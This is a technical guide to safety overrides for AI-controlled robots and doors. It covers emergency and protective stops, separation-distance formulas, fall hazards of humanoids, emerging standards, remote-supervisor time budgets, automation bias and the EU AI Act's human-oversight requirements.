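A person may reach an emergency stop button too late. On the packaging machine, someone 5 metres from the nearest button needs about 3 seconds to walk there, plus time to react. In those 3 seconds, the arm would move 6 metres at 2 metres a second.

Fences and scanners work during those 3 seconds. Leuze therefore ranks the emergency stop below both technical safeguards and changes to the machine's design. The button is for dangers that the safeguards miss, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor. If a supplier offers an extra button in place of part of a fence, the designer should refuse.

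### Protective stops and enabling devices

A safeguard starts a protective stop automatically. According to IBF Solutions, a protective stop ends only the hazardous functions that the safeguard is there to control, while an emergency stop ends all of the machine's hazardous functions. For example, opening the robot's gate need not stop a press that has its own guard and can't be reached through that gate. Category 2 can suit a brief protective stop if a safety function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

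Sometimes a technician has to be inside the fence while the motors have power, usually to teach the robot a movement. An enabling device then lets the robot move only while she holds a switch in its middle position.

| Position of the switch | Effect |
|---|---|
| Released | Protective stop |
| Pressed halfway | Robot may move if a separate command tells it to |
| Squeezed fully | Protective stop |

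The switch has a third position because frightened people may clench their hands instead of letting go. When they then release the switch, it must not enable the robot again as it passes back through the middle position. It protects only the person holding it, so a second technician inside the fence needs another device.

The 2025 robot standard also requires a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres a second. If stopping takes half a second in all, an arm at that speed moves at most 12.5 centimetres before it stops, compared with up to a metre at 2 metres a second. This is why technicians teach robots at low speed even though they are holding a stop control.

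The planner should not be able to move the arm while the technician has the pendant. According to IDEC, which makes enabling switches, the standard's second part has a new section on local control, remote control and "single point-of-control", which means that the robot accepts commands from only one source at a time. Otherwise, the planner could send a different movement while the technician is holding the switch halfway for one she has chosen.

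### Wireless stops

A wired stop button also stops the robot if its cable breaks, because a break cuts the current just as pressing the button does. To provide the same protection, a wireless button should continuously send a signal that means "running is allowed", and the receiver should stop the robot when that signal ends. A button that transmits only when pressed fails silently if its battery is flat, the person is out of range or another device is jamming the channel.

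The time the receiver waits before treating the signal as lost adds to the stopping distance, as it does with the planner's watchdog. With a half-second limit, a mobile robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 75 centimetres before it starts to brake. The stopping calculation should include that delay even if a button press normally reaches the receiver within a few milliseconds, because someone may press the button just after the signal drops.

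When the signal returns, the robot should stay stopped until someone resets it. ISO 13850 has a separate clause on resetting wireless stations. A person carrying a wireless station can be behind a rack or in the next room, so the reset should require someone to look at the robot first.

Portable stations also make it easy to stop the wrong robot. If a technician picks up the station paired with Robot 4 and Robot 7 rolls towards her, pressing the button will not stop Robot 7. Each station should show its robot's number in large characters, and a station that is switched off or unpaired should not look like a working emergency stop. Each robot also needs a fixed stop button on its body for people who have no station.

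### What the 2025 robot standard changed

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, required only a few safety functions. The 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which says every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. A buyer comparing an older robot with a newer one should therefore ask for each robot's list of safety functions, because "complies with ISO 10218" doesn't identify the edition unless the year is given.

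KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* says that robots now fall into two classes with different functional safety requirements. ANSI lists further requirements for design and operating modes. The new edition also covers cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. It includes requirements for robots that work beside people, which The Robot Report traces to an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066.

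Part 2, which covers the finished installation, is three times as long as before, according to IDEC. Its new sections include ones on safety functions and the normal stop. An annex on how safety functions must perform is normative, so a company claiming to follow the standard has to apply it. This helps inspectors because installers now have to specify more of what each stop does.

### How far away the detector has to be

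A protective stop is useful only if it finishes before the person arrives. ISO 13855 sets the separation distance, S, which is the minimum distance between a detector's field and the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z.

K is the speed at which a person approaches, taken as 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand or arm. A designer who calculates a distance of more than 500 millimetres using 2,000 may recalculate with 1,600, but the distance must still be at least 500 millimetres. T is the time from the detector's response until the safeguard has reduced the risk as intended. It includes the delay in the electronics, the time the machine takes to run down, and a tolerance. A designer who measures T uses the highest of ten results, because the average would be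 too short for about half of the stops.

With K = 1,600 millimetres a second and T = 0.5 seconds, the first term is 800 millimetres. The allowances can exceed that. DDS covers how far a hand or body can get past the detector before it responds, and Z covers measurement errors and features of the application. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), on cameras and scanners that monitor a volume, sets out the parts:

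| Symbol | What the allowance covers |
|---|---|
| DDO | Reaching over the detection field |
| DDT | Reaching through it |
| DDU | Reaching under it |
| ZP | Error in the measured position of the person |
| ZM | Error in the measured position of the machine |
| ZR | Measurement errors caused by a reflector near the detector |
| ZF | Too little clearance under a moving machine, which could catch a foot |
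| ZB | Loss of braking power on a moving machine |
| d | How far something must enter a 3D field before the device reliably detects it |

DDS is the largest of the three reaching distances, because a person reaches the danger by one route at a time. Any Z terms that apply are added together.

For a scanner that monitors a flat field near the floor, DDS is fixed at 1,200 millimetres. Leuze's *Parallel approach* explains that such a scanner detects only legs, and a person can lean that far over the field. With T = 0.5 seconds, the edge of the field must be 2,000 millimetres plus Z from the danger.

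A camera system above the robot can do better if it detects small objects. DGUV gives a formula for systems whose smallest reliably detected object, de, measures more than 40 and up to 55 millimetres:

DDT = 12 × (de − 40) + 208.

For a system that can reliably detect objects as small as 55 millimetres, DDT is 388 millimetres, the length of a forearm and outstretched hand. A system that can reliably detect only objects of 70 millimetres or more may miss the whole arm, so DDT rises to 850 millimetres.

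The field's height also matters, because someone might reach over it. In DGUV's worked examples, reaching over adds nothing to the required separation distance once the cylindrical field is 2,200 millimetres high for the finer system or 1,400 millimetres for the coarser one. DGUV's closing recommendations appear to reverse which system needs the taller field, so a designer should check the height against the standard.

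### What a slower AI detector adds

Suppose a factory replaces the camera system's conventional software with a learned model that recognises people, and T rises from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. Such a delay can easily arise, because a model that analyses ten images a second and waits for three detections in a row can take 0.3 seconds to send a stop, not counting computation time. The example uses DGUV's allowances of 50 millimetres for ZP and 55 millimetres for d.

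| Term | T = 0.5 s | T = 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| K × T | 800 mm | 1,440 mm |
| DDT | 388 mm | 388 mm |
| ZP | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| d | 55 mm | 55 mm |
| S | 1,293 mm | 1,933 mm |

The slower model adds 640 millimetres on every side. If the robot reaches 1.5 metres from its centre, the monitored circle grows by half, from about 24.5 to 37 square metres. People walking past then trigger a stop more often. DGUV found that some operators accept such stops if they lose little production, and recommends keeping the field small so that staff have less reason to bypass it.

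A faster response can make up for coarser resolution. A system that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or larger but responds in 0.5 seconds needs an S of 1,770 millimetres, which is 163 millimetres less than the slow model with finer resolution. A buyer should calculate S for each product before paying for better recognition.

If the robot itself is moving towards the person, the 2024 edition adds a term for its travel, SM. Pilz gives the version for when nobody knows which way the person will approach. At a steady speed with no possible acceleration, it reduces to

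SM = v₀T − (b/2)tₘ²,

where v₀ is the robot's speed, b its deceleration and tₘ the time it spends braking. For a mobile robot at 1 metre a second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, tₘ is 0.2 seconds. SM is then 400 millimetres when T is 0.5 seconds and 800 when it is 0.9. The slower detector now costs 1,040 millimetres instead of 640, because both the person and the robot keep moving during the delay.

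None of this covers a model that fails to detect someone. A walking person gets 1.6 metres closer every second they go undetected. The ISO standard also excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres a second covers 2 metres in half a second, compared with 0.8 metres for someone walking. In a corridor where people run for a lift, a fence is better protection than a detector.

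American designers will find equivalent requirements in ANSI B11.19, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025).

### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

The stops described so far assume that a robot without power stays where it is, but a two-legged robot falls.

A falling robot behaves roughly like a rigid pole of height h tipping over from its foot. The top of the pole hits the floor at a speed of √(3gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres a second. If the robot is leaning 5 degrees when it loses power, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real robot folds at the knees and hips, so it may land more slowly and closer to where it stood, but a person beside it still has little time to get out of the way.

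Category 0 therefore creates a new hazard, which ISO 13850 does not allow an emergency stop to do. Category 2 would keep the robot balancing, but an emergency stop may not use it. This leaves category 1, in which the robot lowers itself under power and then switches off. ISO allows a "predetermined shutdown sequence", and a controlled crouch could be one.

| Approach | What happens after the stop | Main weakness |
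|---|---|---|
| Controlled crouch | Robot lowers itself to a stable position, then loses power | Needs working motors, sensors, battery and balance control |
| Supported fall | A tether or frame catches the robot | Works only where the support reaches |
| Wheeled base | Robot brakes and stays upright without power | Can tip if it brakes hard with a raised load |
| Exclusion zone | Robot falls where nobody is standing | Takes up floor space and keeps people away from the work |

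#### A controlled crouch

A fixed program should control the crouch, as with the approved exits for other robots. The program has to work when the robot is on a slope, halfway through a step or holding a box.

T should include the time the robot takes to crouch, since the risk remains until it is down. If detection and reaction take 0.5 seconds and the crouch takes 2, a person walking towards the robot covers 4 metres before it is down, compared with 0.8 metres for the arm. This is only an estimate and does not establish compliance, because ISO 13855 excludes "gravity falls" from its scope. But it shows why a humanoid that stops "immediately" may still need a large clear area.

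Even an unfinished crouch can soften a fall. A robot that falls from a height of 0.9 metres hits the floor at about 5 metres a second by the pole estimate, with roughly half the energy of a fall from 1.7 metres. The designer also has to decide how long to wait for the robot to reach a stable position. If it has not reached one after, say, 3 seconds, cutting the power may drop it, but leaving the power on allows a faulty controller to keep moving it.

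#### A supported fall

In a laboratory, an overhead tether can catch a walking robot when its control fails completely. A robot on a loose tether falls until the line is tight and may then swing into someone. A factory could hang the tether from a rail above a fixed workstation, but this loses much of the benefit of a robot that can walk.

Some robots may brace themselves with their arms when falling, or turn to land on a padded side. This mainly protects the robot. Its weight could still injure a person underneath, and a fast-moving bracing arm could hit someone.

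#### A wheeled base

Three or more wheels can keep a robot upright without power, provided the base is wide enough for its height. It tips when its deceleration exceeds about

g × b / h,

where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of gravity to the wheels it would tip over, and h is the height of that centre. With b = 0.25 metres and h = 0.8 metres, the limit is about 3.1 metres per second squared. Raising a load can lift the centre of gravity to 1.2 metres and cut the limit to about 2. A brake set to 2.5 would then pass a test with an empty robot and tip a loaded one.

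A wheeled robot that brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared needs at least 56 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres a second. Wheels are often a better choice than legs on a flat factory floor. But a robot that balances on two wheels falls over like a two-legged one, so a buyer should ask whether the robot stays upright when switched off.

#### An exclusion zone

Distance is the only one of these measures that still works when the robot's whole control system has failed and no support is holding it up. A 1.7-metre robot walking at 1 metre a second could land up to about 2.9 metres ahead of where it lost power, if it kept its forward speed during a 1.2-second fall. An outstretched arm or a long load adds to that distance. A fence this far away is enough by itself, but a detector has to be placed farther away because people keep walking after it responds.

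The exclusion zone should be the default for a robot whose crouch nobody has verified. Where people have to work closer, a wheeled base is easier to justify. A proven crouch can reduce how often the robot falls, but the designer still has to plan for a power failure or broken joint that prevents the crouch.

### The standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard yet settles these questions for factories. According to BSI's page on a proposed new standard, ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that actively control their stability; ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around; and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

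The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs, wheels or something else. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so national bodies can still comment and the text can still change. Manufacturers therefore can't yet claim to comply with a final version.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, told a conference in early 2026 that publication was planned for about May 2028. ZDNet Korea reports that the project was approved in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, which Franklin called fast for a standard, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin also said the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, which helps explain why the scope depends on balance instead of shape. *How Global Safety Standards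 for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a component maker in the working group, describes members debating the draft language for several days at a time.

A robot whose base is stable without power may instead fall under ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, which is still at the earlier working-draft stage.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, or by about April 2028. If this forecast and the one for the standard both hold, the first fenceless robots will arrive before the standard. Companies' forecasts about robots often slip, and so do standards. Research offers only partial help in the meantime. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt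 with physical safety, including control that copes with falls and hardware failures, while fewer addressed standards.

Until 2028, a buyer has to ask the supplier for the evidence. The supplier should be able to show what the robot does when someone presses the emergency stop, and when the battery connection fails, while it is standing, while it is stepping and while it is carrying its heaviest load.

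### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025 in a dispute that concerns the emergency stop. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

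According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, Gruendel had recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency-stop system. He alleges that his most detailed warnings covered the robot's force and the end of safety certification work, and that the company dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction". Kalil's blog post on the suit, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists further allegations, including that Figure dropped the emergency stop's certification and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency-stop controls.

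Figure disputes this account. A spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel "was terminated due to poor performance", according to the technology site dev.ua. The complaint's claims about the robots are unproven allegations.

Even if Figure had kept the certification, a buyer would need to know what it covered. A certificate for the button and its circuit could show that pressing the button reliably cuts power to the motors, but it wouldn't cover where a balancing robot lands when it loses power and falls.

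## Giving people the authority and time to intervene

Even a working stop button may not protect anyone if the person who should press it notices the danger too late or thinks they aren't allowed to press it. The designer therefore has to decide people's role in each action the AI controller takes, and then check that they have enough time to intervene.

### Four ways to involve a person

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person overseeing AI is usually described as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor and step in when needed, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review overall results. For doors and robots, it is more useful to ask what happens if the person does nothing, because they may be on the phone, asleep or cut off by a network fault.

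| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The action does not happen | A guard lets in a visitor whom the AI controller has recognised |
| Veto within a time window | The action goes ahead when the window closes | The office locks against entry in 60 seconds unless a guard objects |
| Supervision with the power to interrupt | The action continues | A technician watches the fenced arm load castings |
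| Hold-to-run control | The motion stops | A caretaker holds down a button to lower a heavy shutter |

Unlike the enabling device on a robot pendant, a hold-to-run control commands the motion itself.

The designer should choose the arrangement in which doing nothing leaves people safe. None of the four is acceptable for unlocking an exit from inside, because people should be able to leave without anyone's help. Requiring a guard's approval suits unlocking a door for someone outside, because the door stays locked if the guard doesn't answer.

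A veto window is enough for locking a door against entry, because people inside can still leave if the command was a mistake. If the lock can also hold people in, someone should check the room and approve the command first, though it is better to change the lock so that it always opens from the inside.

A veto window is a dangerous way to start a robot. If Cell 4 starts 30 seconds after a message unless somebody objects, it could start with someone inside because nobody read the message. Under the same rule that applies to AI schedulers, a person at the cell has to approve the start if anyone could have entered. Hold-to-run control is safer when someone has to stand close to a slowly moving machine. Stopping a robot should need no approval, and nobody should be able to veto it. A supervisor can also have the ability to stop the robot, but the scanner and the people nearby should be able to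 stop it without waiting for the supervisor.

Approval works only if there are few requests. A guard who receives 300 in an eight-hour shift gets one every 96 seconds and will soon approve them by habit. The designer can reduce the number by letting the AI controller take harmless actions without approval.

### A time budget for a remote supervisor

Suppose a supervisor in another building watches a mobile robot by video and sees it turn towards someone. The times below are illustrative assumptions.

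| Step | Assumed time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the supervisor | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| They notice that something has changed | 1.5 s | 1.75 s |
| They understand what is happening | 1.5 s | 3.25 s |
| They decide to stop the robot | 1.0 s | 4.25 s |
| They reach the button and press it | 0.5 s | 4.75 s |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.25 s | 5.0 s |
| The robot stops | 1.0 s | 6.0 s |

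At 1 metre a second, the robot travels 6 metres in 6 seconds. Braking steadily over the last second would shorten that by half a metre, but a supervisor who reacted half a second later would add it back. If the other person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by up to 15.6 metres.

The network delay is realistic for a good connection. *Advice not control*, by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American support centres and 250 for those abroad. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators of self-driving vehicles in 2026. It found that the delays varied and concluded that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was unsafe. But removing the network delay entirely would save only half a second here, because the supervisor accounts for 4.5 of the 6 seconds.

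The designer can compare the total with the time each hazard allows:

| Hazard | Time before harm | Can a remote supervisor be the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moving at 2 m/s, 1 metre from someone | 0.5 s | No |
| Mobile robot moving at 1 m/s, 3 metres from someone standing still | 3 s | No |
| Powered gate closing on someone | 4 s | No |
| Mobile robot heading for the wrong bay, 30 metres away | 30 s | Perhaps, if they are watching |
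| Office wrongly locked against entry | Minutes | Yes, if someone can reach them |

The first three need a fence, a scanner or a limit on force, however good the supervisor is. Someone standing beside the robot avoids the network delay and may react faster, but still can't reliably stop the arm in half a second.

### How quickly people react

Laboratory reaction times can make a human safeguard look better than it is. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, had nine men watch a robot arm repeat a movement 20 to 30 times and press a button when it overshot its target, which it did three times. They reacted in about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres a second and 0.25 seconds at 45 centimetres a second, because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The men had practised, had nothing else to do and were waiting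 for the fault.

Helander and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, and 1.42 seconds at two standard deviations above the average. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second, the speed today's standard allows for teaching, would travel about 36 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. The earlier researchers had suggested that a technician's face might be only 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot during teaching, so a slow response could be too late even at that speed.

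Moving the hand to the stop button takes little of this time. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 men from letting go of a touch pad to pressing a stop button on the same pendant. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, depending on the button's size and position. The men were about 7 per cent faster with a button an inch across than with one half that size, and they reached buttons on the front fastest. A well-placed button helps, but it saves only hundredths of a second, while noticing and understanding the problem may take several seconds.

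Partly automated cars provide better evidence about people who are busy with something else. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking control back from the car. In one analysis of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave shorter averages, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer.

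The mean is a poor basis for a time budget because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment in the review, young drivers on the phone in heavy traffic averaged 3.66 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.24, so someone two standard deviations slower than average would need about 6.1 seconds. That would use up the whole six-second budget, leaving no time for network delay or braking. The measured time also ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, before the car has avoided anything. And these drivers were signalled to take over, while the remote supervisor has to notice the problem unaided.

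Giving people much more time doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have some time to spare, but worse when the warning comes far too early, partly because they may dismiss it as a false alarm. A robot that needs help should therefore alert its supervisor when the supervisor can see the problem, and stop if nobody responds.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

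A supervisor may watch a robot for months before it does anything dangerous. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that long routine monitoring makes people's attention drift, and that a sudden hazard then demands a great deal from them at once.

Their own experiment tested whether a different kind of display helps. Eighteen people monitored simulated cars and drones using screens, a vest that vibrated on the side where a hazard was, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, but didn't rate the work as harder. Each hazard came about ten seconds into a trial, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vest would still help after six quiet hours. In a factory, the vest could also warn only of hazards that a sensor had detected, and the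 same sensor could stop the robot directly.

People with more experience of robots may intervene later than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and stepped in once per run, when they thought it was in difficulty. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. People who knew robots better gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself and stepped in closer to the point where it got stuck.

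Waiting does little harm when the robot is alone in a tunnel, but it uses up the time available to intervene when someone is standing in front of the robot. The study included only five experienced users and no danger to people, so it is weak evidence about emergencies. It does suggest that training should teach supervisors to wait when the robot is stuck but to stop it immediately when it approaches a person.

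### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports and to discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, found in aviation and in monitoring work. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when it is wrong. A guard might miss a jammed exit because no alert appeared, or approve a mistaken lock command.

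In a randomised experiment that the report cites, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. On many control screens, accepting the AI's proposal takes one click, while rejecting it requires choosing a reason from a menu. The designer should make rejecting at least as easy as accepting.

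The bias isn't universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to be quick. A trained technician at a familiar robot may therefore be less prone to the bias, but a guard who clicks through routine requests all night may behave more like the online workers.

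An employer can measure its own staff's bias towards the AI's recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software that helps pathologists, describes a method that counts how often a wrong suggestion overturns an initially correct judgement. Guards could look at recorded door scenes, say whether they would lock the door, then see the AI's recommendation and answer again. If wrong recommendations overturn 15 of 100 correct answers, guards should also look at the camera image and make their own decision before seeing the recommendation in daily work.

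### One person and several robots

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on groups of humanoid robots, reports that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce a supervisor's awareness of what each one is doing. Greater automation may also make the supervisor complacent.

Fan-out is a common estimate of how many robots one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones, explains that it depends on how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction with it takes. In its simplest form, fan-out is the active time divided by the interaction time. If a robot works for 10 minutes for every 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 20.

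At that figure, the supervisor is busy every second and has no time for an emergency. With ten robots, they are busy half the time, so there is an even chance that they are helping another robot when an emergency occurs. If they finish that task first, the wait averages 15 seconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre a second covers 15 metres before they look at it.

Software can direct a supervisor's attention to the robots that most need it. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that prioritises robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. But it does not account for network delays or the time a supervisor needs to switch between robots. In a simulated task with two robots, software that used eye movements to estimate whether the supervisor was aware of the situation was right 74 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable for deciding whether a robot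 can safely keep moving.

Robotaxi companies have far more vehicles per staff member. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), the Chinese company WeRide went from 10 to 40 cars per operator in a year, though in Saudi Arabia it still had three cars per operator.

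These ratios do not show that one person can keep 40 robots safe. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars but do not continuously monitor the cars, which can reject their advice. Axios reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. A factory manager whose supplier promises one supervisor for 40 robots should ask what protects people while that supervisor is looking at another robot.

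Watching a fleet and helping one vehicle may also require different people. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that nobody can do both at once, and assigns the two jobs to a fleet manager and a remote operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) raises the question of who looks after the other vehicles when an operator takes over one of them. In a factory, the simplest answer is to stop the other robots unless another supervisor accepts responsibility for them or they can run safely without one.

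### Who may stop and who may restart

The authority to make a system safer should be much wider than the authority to put people back at risk.

| Action | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Stop a robot or open an exit | Anyone nearby, including visitors and contractors |
| Stop a robot remotely | Any supervisor on duty |
| Restart a robot after someone may have entered its area | A trained person who has checked the area on site |
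| Re-lock a door after an emergency release | A named member of staff who knows why someone released it |

The lists of people who can restart robots or re-lock doors should cover every shift. If only the day manager can restart the robot, the night staff will eventually find a way round the rule or hesitate to stop the robot.

Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain that hesitation. The theory treats an operator as weighing evidence that a movement is dangerous against evidence that it is safe. In simplified form, they should press the button when the evidence favours danger by more than

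β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C / M),

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous, C the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of missing a real danger. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Then β is about 0.1, so the operator should press even when the evidence favours "safe" by almost ten to one.

Now suppose managers question everyone who stops the line, and a needless stop feels 100 times as bad to the operator. β rises to about 10, so the operator waits until the evidence favours danger by ten to one. With the same robot and button, the operator now lets many dangerous movements continue. Helander and colleagues warn of this effect where there is pressure to "keep the line moving" or a heavy penalty for restarting the robot.

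A written rule should therefore state that nobody will be punished for a mistaken stop, and it should cover agency staff and contractors, who may fear losing work. It needn't protect deliberate sabotage. Two needless five-minute stops a week would add up to about nine hours a year, which may reassure managers who worry that the rule invites them. If one robot prompts many of the stops, it may be moving in a way that frightens people, and the engineers should find out why. They can also shorten the restart procedure, as long as someone still checks the area.

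### Returning to automatic control

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about who or what is in control. For example, a technician switches the fenced arm to manual, moves it aside and puts down the pendant to fetch a tool. After five minutes without input, the software returns control to the planner. She comes back, sees the arm where she left it, assumes it is still in manual and reaches into its path.

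The same thing can happen at the office door. A guard sets a door to "unlocked" while movers carry furniture out. The door has no lever on the inside. At six o'clock the AI controller resumes its schedule and locks the door. The guard believes the door is still under manual control and tells the movers they can leave that way.

Conversely, a remote supervisor may steer a robot by hand and assume it will still avoid obstacles, when manual mode has switched this off. A person may also think they are in control when they are only giving advice, as with Waymo's assistants. The companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

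A safer return to automatic control has these steps:

1. The system stays in manual mode until a person ends it, however long that takes.
2. The person who took control, or someone who has formally taken over from them, checks that the area is clear.
3. They turn a switch at the door or machine to "automatic".
4. A light and a sound announce the change, and nothing moves for a few seconds.
5. The AI controller discards its old commands and makes a new plan from the current situation.

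A lost connection or a flat pendant battery should stop the machine instead of returning it to automatic mode. The mode light should show the state of the safety controller, because the AI controller's record may be out of date. The light also has to be where people work, since a technician with her head under the conveyor won't see a screen across the room. A key switch is harder to misread because anyone can see or feel its position, but this is true only if software can't change the mode without moving the switch.

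If a supervisor takes manual control of three robots and goes home at the end of a shift, the next supervisor may assume that all three are running automatically. The incoming supervisor should read each robot's mode aloud from its display before taking over.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A pause button that leaves a casting half inside a press would not meet the last requirement, nor would a power switch that makes a two-legged robot fall on someone.

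The article sets no time limit for an interruption, so a stop button could be lawful even if a supervisor has no realistic chance of pressing it in time. The designer still has to work out the time budget. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published guidance on the article.

The dates changed in 2026. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the short name for the amending regulation discussed earlier, the requirements for high-risk systems apply as follows:

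| System | How the requirement applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | Article 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that remain in Section A of Annex I | Article 14, unless the Commission limits it because product law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery, including robots | Through new rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

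An AI controller that locks the office based on badge records and a calendar is probably outside Annex III, but one that identifies people by their faces from a distance may be inside it. A robot's planner is covered only if it meets the definition of a safety component given earlier.

Systems already in use on these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that buys an AI-controlled lock or robot in the meantime can require in the purchase contract that people be able to override it and stop it safely.

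### Does a person in the loop add safety?

Critics of human oversight argue that it often gives a company someone to blame without making anyone safer. A supplier can sell robots that need constant supervision, have one person supervise twenty of them, and call any accident "operator error". The time budget supports this criticism. If the robot was 3 metres from the victim when it turned, the supervisor could not have stopped it in time, and naming them as the safeguard hid the fact that there was none.

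Evidence on automation bias also supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people saw a model's score before deciding. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it and reproduced the model's pattern. Approval from someone who nearly always agrees with the model adds little protection, but a manager may treat it as a reason to remove a scanner.

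Defenders of human intervention can reply that people notice problems no sensor was designed to detect, such as a lunchtime crowd behind a locked door, and that there are often minutes to act. Experts doing familiar work also seem less prone to automation bias. Without a person to intervene, the AI would still make mistakes, and the people affected would have nobody to ask for help.

The critics and defenders are mostly talking about different hazards. The critics are right about fast hazards and about approvals that have become a habit, while the defenders are right about slow hazards, especially when people at the door or machine can see the problem and act on it directly.

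*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions for real human control that help settle who is responsible. The system must respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. An arrangement that gives a supervisor three seconds to do six seconds' work meets neither condition. Responsibility then lies with whoever approved the arrangement, and the employer should record that person's name next to the time budget before the robot starts work.

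## Calculating and testing whether the override will work

An override can fail without anyone noticing, because people rarely use it. If the contacts of the fire-alarm relay have welded together, the alarm can no longer release a magnetic lock, but the lock still opens for every cardholder because a different relay lets them in. A seized latch on a back door also looks normal until someone pushes the bar.

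NTNU, a Norwegian university, uses the term "dangerous undetected" for failures that stay hidden until a proof test or a real emergency. A proof test is a periodic check for failures that normal operation would not reveal. At the office door, it might mean setting off a smoke detector to check that the lock releases. How often to test can partly be calculated.

### The chance that a release has failed

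The average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is the chance that a release will not work if someone needs it at a random moment. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also define it as the fraction of time the release is out of order.

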